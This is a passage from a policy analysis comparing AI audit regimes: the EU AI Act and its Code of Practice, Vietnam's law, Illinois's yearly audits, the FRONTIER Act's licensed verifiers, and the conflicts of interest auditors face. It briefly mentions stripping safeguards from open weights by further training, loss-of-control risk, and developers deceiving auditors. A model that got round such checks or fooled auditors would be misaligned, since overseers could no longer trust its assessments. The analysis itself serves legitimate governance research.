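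Standards thus determine what an assessor looks for and, in some cases, whether an outside assessor is required. If standards are late, makers of biometric systems and some products lose the option of self-assessment, so more of them must use notified bodies when those bodies have the least guidance. The Omnibus gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the rules.

### Changes after the assessment

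A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. If the company behind Tansy turned a tool approved for adults into one for infants, the tool would need a new assessment.

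Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the maker described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Tansy's maker could state, for instance, that Tansy will learn from new clinical guidelines every month and that each new version must match or exceed the old one on a fixed set of dosing questions. If a notified body issued the original certificate, the maker must tell it about any other change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary.

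### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers need no outside approval to release a general-purpose model, but the most advanced models carry extra duties, none of which involves a notified body. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it. They must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

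A developer can show that it meets them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts responsible for the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

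Under the Code, a developer completes a full assessment of systemic risks before releasing a model and may proceed only if the developer itself judges the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The office may therefore first read the full report after the model is in use.

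An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a pre-market audit. The developer must test the model for systemic risks and also have external evaluators test it. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, management and operations, and must have expertise in the risk concerned. The developer must give them adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

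There are two exceptions to the requirement for external evaluators. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from small gains that add no material risk), and there must be no known difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A new flagship model clearly more capable than its predecessors could hardly qualify, but a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model often could.

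The other exception applies when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the absence of evaluators in its report to the AI Office. The provision is sensible in a field with few experts, but it also lets the developer proceed with the release on schedule without an outside evaluation.

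When external evaluators take part, they report what the model can do and the developer decides whether that is acceptable, so their work is not an audit in the strict sense. The Code also mentions third-party auditors who could examine the company's overall risk management, but only "if available".

### Vietnam's law

Vietnam has adopted a similar system, and its rules came into force before the EU's corresponding ones. The law, which the government has translated into English (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The company supplying a system classifies it and, if the risk is high or medium, notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology before anyone uses it.

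In Vietnam, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes into service and again after significant changes. The prime minister issues a list of the systems that a registered or recognised outside organisation must certify. Suppliers of other high-risk systems may assess themselves or hire such an organisation. As in the EU, some high-risk systems therefore need no outside examination. But in Vietnam the prime minister can extend or shorten the list of systems that do, so the extent of pre-market auditing depends heavily on the executive.

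The Vietnamese law also protects commercial secrets more strongly. Suppliers must explain to the authorities how a high-risk system works, but they do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. Assessment organisations must be independent and competent, and government agencies monitor them periodically. The law leaves much of the detail, including the technical capacity these organisations need, to government regulations.

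### Three hard cases

#### A model that changes every week

A check before sale suits a product that stays the same afterwards, but a developer could release a new version of its AI model every week. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat anything the original developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so these weekly versions would not legally count as new models.

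The Code of Practice covers part of this gap. If a deliberate change materially alters what the model can do, or undermines the developer's case that its risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But if external evaluators take 20 business days, the developer will have released several newer versions by the time they finish.

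Many small changes can also add up to a large one. The Code reduces this risk because a version that skipped parts of the assessment does not seem to qualify as a reference for later versions, so the maker would have to compare each weekly version with the last one that was fully assessed. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on planned changes, so a notified body would partly be auditing the maker's rules for updating the system. Auditing those rules seems workable if they include a test that can stop a bad update, but pointless if they only promise regular improvements.

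#### A model used only inside the company

A company that never sells its AI can still fall under the Act. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a high-risk system, so an employer that builds a program to sort its job applicants must assess the program before using it. The employer would carry out this assessment itself, as with other employment systems.

The law is less clear about a general-purpose model that only its developer uses. The Commission counts internal use as placing the model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Otherwise the Act's exemption for research and testing before release may apply. A model that handles customers' complaints would probably count as placed on the market. One that helps engineers train the next model might not, although it could be more dangerous.

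Under the Code, developers should assess systemic risks continuously during development, with lighter tests at chosen points. But they must carry out the full assessment, with external evaluators, only before the model goes on the market. An audit of risks that arise inside the company would have to be triggered by something other than a sale, such as the start of internal use or a certain level of capability.

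#### Open weights that others modify

The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, unless their model carries systemic risk. They must then assess it before release, like other developers of such models.

Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards by further training can take a tiny fraction of that, so a dangerous modification may trigger no new assessment. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

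Anyone who turns a general model into a high-risk system, such as a program for marking exams, faces stricter rules and must carry out the conformity assessment for the new use. Vietnam similarly requires an organisation that materially modifies a system to reassess its risk category, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

Open weights therefore weaken a pre-market audit, since auditors cannot examine every later version, but they also make it more important. An authority can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recover copies from thousands of private computers. An independent audit before release may be the last useful one, and auditors would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. In line with this, the Code calls for tests of how well safeguards resist further training.

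### Delay and the shortage of assessors

Critics of pre-market audits fear that makers will wait months for an assessor while useful products stay off the market. Medical devices are a strong example. Stricter EU rules began to apply in May 2021 and required new certificates even for many devices that had been on sale for years. According to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. Thirty-six bodies were designated to assess devices at that time. The EU then moved the final deadlines for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

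In May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* of bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" of the AI Act for medical devices. It expected that procedures for designating its members under the Act might begin only in early 2027, which would leave no bodies designated under the Act to assess medical AI at the end of 2026. Its members would then have less than two years to obtain a designation and assess every product that needs a certificate by August 2028. The slow appointment of national authorities adds to the problem, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

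Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, but the final text of the Omnibus, adopted two months later, addressed part of their concern. A notified body that already assesses medical devices or other regulated products may also assess their AI if an authority has checked the body's independence and AI competence. It must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. Where product law allows, it can send one application for both purposes, and it needs to apply only once, even if it works under several product laws.

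The backlog in medical device certification came largely from older products that needed new certificates, whereas the AI Act exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. This exemption should lower the initial peak in demand for assessments. But it lets a maker avoid an assessment by selling a system before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would make it safer.

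The medical-device queue is therefore a good argument against extending compulsory audits quickly to all high-risk AI, because many makers of hiring, credit-scoring and exam software have never dealt with a notified body. It is a weaker argument against the present rules, because most products that need an outside check for their AI already need one for other reasons. The AI requirements lengthen those assessments without creating a separate queue, though the extra work could coincide with the extended deadlines for older medical devices.

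Audits of the most advanced general-purpose models would pose a different problem, a shortage of experts. Suppose that ten developers each release four such models a year, and that a separate team spends four weeks testing each model for each of the four risks the Code specifies: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That would be 640 weeks of work, or about 14 teams working 45 weeks a year. Europe could afford 14 teams, but it would have to recruit them from the few experts whom agencies and developers already compete for.

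## Periodic audits and licensed verifiers in American law

American lawmakers have mostly chosen periodic checks on AI developers over an examination before each release. In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether a developer obeys the law and follows its frontier AI framework, the document that states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Illinois has enacted a law requiring these audits yearly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require them nationwide. It would also add licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) for the largest developers. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the developer has reduced the risk enough.

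### The yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither state's law has a similar audit requirement.

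The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audit of "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26-operation threshold for frontier models and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, such as the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack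 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. The delay gives the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to build auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

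The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed.

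Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, public statements and the reports that accompany new models, but not the separate duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

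A developer breaks the law if it fails to have the audit done or to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Audits against a company's own promises

The main objection to compliance audits is that they reward weak promises. Suppose a developer called Harrow promises that outside biologists will test each new model for eight weeks, while its competitor Linden promises only "appropriate testing". If Harrow cuts the tests to six weeks for one model, its auditor must report the deviation, and the attorney general may seek a penalty. Linden could test for two days and still pass its audit. Harrow's lawyers would probably advise it to make its promise as vague as Linden's.

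Supporters can reply that the Illinois law leaves less room for empty promises than the example suggests. A framework that skips one of the ten matters doesn't comply. The developer must publish its framework, so customers and critics can compare it with others, and must justify any material change within 30 days. It also must not make materially misleading statements about its risks or how it manages them. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised without first settling how safe a frontier model should be, which experts still dispute.

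This reply is only partly convincing. The list of ten matters specifies what a framework must discuss but not how strict it must be, and comparing frameworks helps only if somebody penalises the company with the weaker one. The FRONTIER Act would address this better by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A framework below the minimum would then break the law even if the company followed it faithfully. But the bill's yearly audit covers only whether the developer follows its framework, whereas an Illinois auditor also checks whether the framework contains what the law requires. Someone other than the yearly auditor would therefore have to compare the framework with the federal minimum.

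### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, license the IVOs and receive their reports.

The bill's yearly compliance audit applies to developers of frontier models that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Much of the text matches the Illinois law, but the bill gives the auditor explicit access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The penalties could also be much larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts separately, so a developer that hired its auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who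 opt in.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If a framework allowed the release of a model that solves fewer than 30% of the tasks in a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a new model solved 22%, a compliance auditor would check that the company ran the test as described and that the score was correct. An IVO would have to assess whether 30% is a safe limit, whether the test resembles the work of building a weapon, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

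Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $20 billion a year and might contribute to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The expected benefits and losses are equal if the catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening each year. One competent IVO might estimate the chance at 1% and approve the safeguards, while another might estimate it at 6% and reject them. Many people would consider even 1% a year intolerable, particularly if the benefits go to people who are not at risk. The Under Secretary's rules could narrow these differences, but the bill does not include a method for making the comparison.

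An IVO must report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to state whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, such as after a serious incident. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the recommended corrections, but the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

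The public would see a summary and a redacted version of each report. Unlike the Illinois authorities, the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's full report and could review redactions that officials consider excessive.

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. It loses the licence if the models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to put its doubts in writing. Losing the licence is also the main sanction it faces, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection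 does not extend to the developer.

### Which developers the texts cover

Suppose three developers have each trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Alder is a start-up that has earned $200 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years. Birch is one of the largest AI companies, and Cedar is an established software company that trained one large model cheaply.

| Developer | Revenue, past three years | AI spending, past three years | Illinois yearly audit | Federal yearly audit | Federal IVO |
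|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $200 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Birch | $8 billion, including $4 billion last year | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | $1.8 billion, including $700 million last year | $600 million | Yes | No | No |

Alder earned $200 million over three years, so it cannot have earned more than $500 million last year and falls outside the Illinois audit requirement. It would still have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Cedar meets the Illinois revenue test but has spent too little on AI to meet the federal one. The table treats each text separately, although the federal bill's sponsors intend the bill to displace state audit requirements such as Illinois's.

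A test based on spending seems better suited to start-ups, which may train very capable models years before they have much revenue. But it could miss a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, and the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them.

None of these duties would apply to the company behind Tansy, because it builds on another company's model. The American developer of that model might need an auditor, but the auditor would have little reason to look at doses of fever medicine. A definition that requires more than 50 victims in a single incident does not cover wrong advice that injures children one family at a time, no matter how many families are affected.

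### Release without approval

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In Illinois, from 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the law gives the agency no power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has a similar filing requirement.

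The yearly audit can also come long after a release. If an Illinois developer receives its audit report in December 2028 and releases a new model in February 2029, an auditor might not examine how the developer handled that release until the end of 2029. By then the developer may have replaced the model. In the meantime, the public has only the developer's own summary of its risk assessments, which it must publish by the time it releases the model.

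An IVO could find a problem earlier, perhaps while a model is still in testing, because its assessment is continuous and covers models that the developer uses internally. But the developer may release a model before the IVO has finished assessing it. The external evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice are closer in timing to a pre-market audit.

### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

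The FRONTIER Act contains a way to stop a model. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, so an IVO that takes a month to reach one has not missed the deadline.

The Secretary can then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including small ones that have no IVO. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of imminent danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

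The timetable is tight for both sides. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it lapses on 15 April at the latest. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on 10 April, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one.

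Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer, so it would do little about copies of an open model that strangers had already downloaded.

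The government could use an order to prevent a release, because an order can cover development. This still differs from pre-market approval, because the release goes ahead unless an official finds evidence of imminent danger in time. The power therefore depends heavily on what the IVO notices, or what the government learns from incident reports and its own tests.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. An export-control order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on fear of an imminent catastrophe and did not follow the emergency-order procedure.

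### Regulatory markets

Licensed verifiers are based on the theory of "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its requirements. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and more effective methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fall short.

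The theory works best when the outcome is easy to measure. A government could set a maximum rate of serious accidents per million kilometres for self-driving cars, let private regulators choose their methods, and count the accidents. If a regulator was too lenient, its clients' accident rates would soon show it. Catastrophes from frontier models are too rare, or too far in the future, to count this way. A lenient verifier and a strict one could both have perfect records for years, while the lenient one attracted more clients. The government would then have to judge the verifiers by their methods, which it might lack the expertise to do.

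The FRONTIER Act adopts most of the scheme, including a public standard, private methods and licences that the government can withdraw. Its verifiers have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, since they recommend corrections instead of setting binding requirements. The bill also allows for a market that is slow to develop. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take clients, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. The top tier would probably contain only a handful of developers, so there may be too little work to support many competing IVOs.

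### California and Virginia

California gives the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) a different meaning. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, an IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding.

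The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main practical incentive is that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, its audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This is much weaker than the protection for certified developers in earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also reproduces. A developer may still find a designation useful when choosing an auditor, although the agency must state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

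AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029 the agency must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must state which California laws they audit under, which standards they apply and why they think their methods are reliable. They do not have to pass an examination to register.

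Registered auditors must tell the client what they found, how to correct each deficiency where appropriate, and what they could not assess. The last item could be particularly useful, because it would show whether a company withheld evidence. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and follow rules on independence. Licensed accountants meet some of these requirements by following their profession's standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and members of the public can report misconduct.

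AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit, so its effect depends on other laws that do. The two California laws prepare for a market in AI audits but create little demand for them. Illinois has created that demand but left developers to find competent auditors.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. When the governor signed HB 797 and an identical Senate bill in April, Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission was to consider how large the risks are, whether they can be measured, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it favoured a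 framework, it also had to examine licensing and which agency could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The state set aside $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), perhaps enough for a few months of one analyst's time.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both conclude that a developer complied with its framework after very different amounts of work. One might have spent a week reading documents the company selected, while the other interviewed engineers and repeated the tests. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose would make such differences visible. The level describes how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit at a high level could conclude that a company is dangerous.

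At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time and relies considerably on what the company provides. AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively deeper access, more independent checking and more attention to the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor verifies the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This might be necessary if, for example, rival countries had to trust each other's developers to respect a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-4 would require new technical methods.

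None of the American texts mentions these levels. An Illinois auditor has a right to materials but no explicit right to question staff or run tests on a model, so a lawful audit could be close to the bottom of the scale. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have year-round access to staff and systems, which is closer to the middle levels. But it would have to ask the developer for access, and a company that hid a dangerous experiment could probably mislead it for some time. A legislature that wanted more assurance could require a minimum level and raise it as methods improve.

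## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays

A company that needs a third-party audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. An auditor that wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to report what the company would like to hear. The yearly audits in Illinois have this conflict of interest, and so do most pre-market examinations by notified bodies in the EU. Even where the European Commission assigns the notified body, the maker pays.

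### When leniency pays

An auditor that discovers a serious fault can report it or overlook it. Reporting the fault may cost the auditor its client. Overlooking it is also risky, because someone may find out, and the auditor could then face fines, lawsuits and the loss of other clients. In purely financial terms, leniency pays if:

*chance of dismissal × future profit from the client > chance of getting caught × loss if caught*

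For example, an audit firm might make a profit of €500,000 a year from an AI developer and expect to keep the client for another eight years, which makes the client worth €4 million. If the firm reports a fault honestly, there is a 60% chance that the developer will dismiss it, an average loss of €2.4 million. If it overlooks the fault, there is a 5% chance that it will be caught and lose €30 million, an average loss of €1.5 million. The firm is therefore €900,000 better off on average if it overlooks the fault.

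Honesty costs the auditor less than leniency once the chance of being caught exceeds 8%. It also costs less if the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, because the auditor then loses nothing by being honest. The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest when leniency would pay more.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

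Since 1996 Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, allowed it to be revoked for a false report, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

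The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
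- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked some of those factories near the end of the trial to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

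The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories audited under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits reduced pollution mostly where the regulator was likely to act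 on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might have learned to corrupt the people who did the re-checks.

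The trial shows that auditors respond strongly to who hires them and who checks their work. This probably applies to AI auditors too, since they face similar financial pressures. It is less clear that the remedy would work for AI, because pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI model. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and compare the numbers. Parts of an AI audit can be rechecked in a similar way, such as whether a developer ran a promised test and what the model scored. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework.

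### Breast implants and company accounts

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system before sale and later made periodic checks. It visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

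PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, so the case is often used to illustrate the conflict of interest. But TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it, and the fraud could have succeeded without a corrupt auditor. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to investigate signs that a device might not comply. An auditor assigned at random and paid from a common fund could have followed the same routine and missed the silicone. The lesson for AI is mainly about how thoroughly auditors examine a model, because a developer could show its auditor a specially prepared version, as PIP prepared its factory. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

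Enron, an American energy company, is a better example of financial pressure. Its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, also sold it other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. When Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Andersen also removed a specialist, Carl Bass, from Enron matters after he objected to Enron's accounting and the company complained. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

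Keeping Enron as a client was a bad bet for Andersen as a whole. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, so even a 0.6% chance of destroying the firm would have outweighed Enron's $52 million in fees. But the partners who handled the Enron account had much more to lose than the rest of the firm if Enron left. A large auditor's reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the people who write the report may not bear most of the loss if that reputation is damaged. An AI audit firm with many clients could have the same problem if it rewarded each team for keeping its own client.

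After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. It also limited the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and gave the choice of auditor to independent members of the company's board. Companies still pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favor of this, according to Duflo and colleagues.

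The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022 and 46% in 2023. A deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. But two decades after the reform, an established profession with detailed standards and a well-funded supervisor still produces many weak audits, and a new profession of AI auditors would start without such standards.

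### Audits of platforms and hiring software

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including how it assesses and reduces the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit and must agree not to do so in the 12 months after it. It also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

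The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several contained negative findings about the companies that paid for them. This is some evidence that an auditor chosen by the company can still criticise it, particularly when the report will become public. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been most informative. Nobody has repeated a random sample of these audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so the number of problems the auditors missed is unknown. The Commission's investigations are only a rough substitute because it chooses cases where it already suspects a breach.

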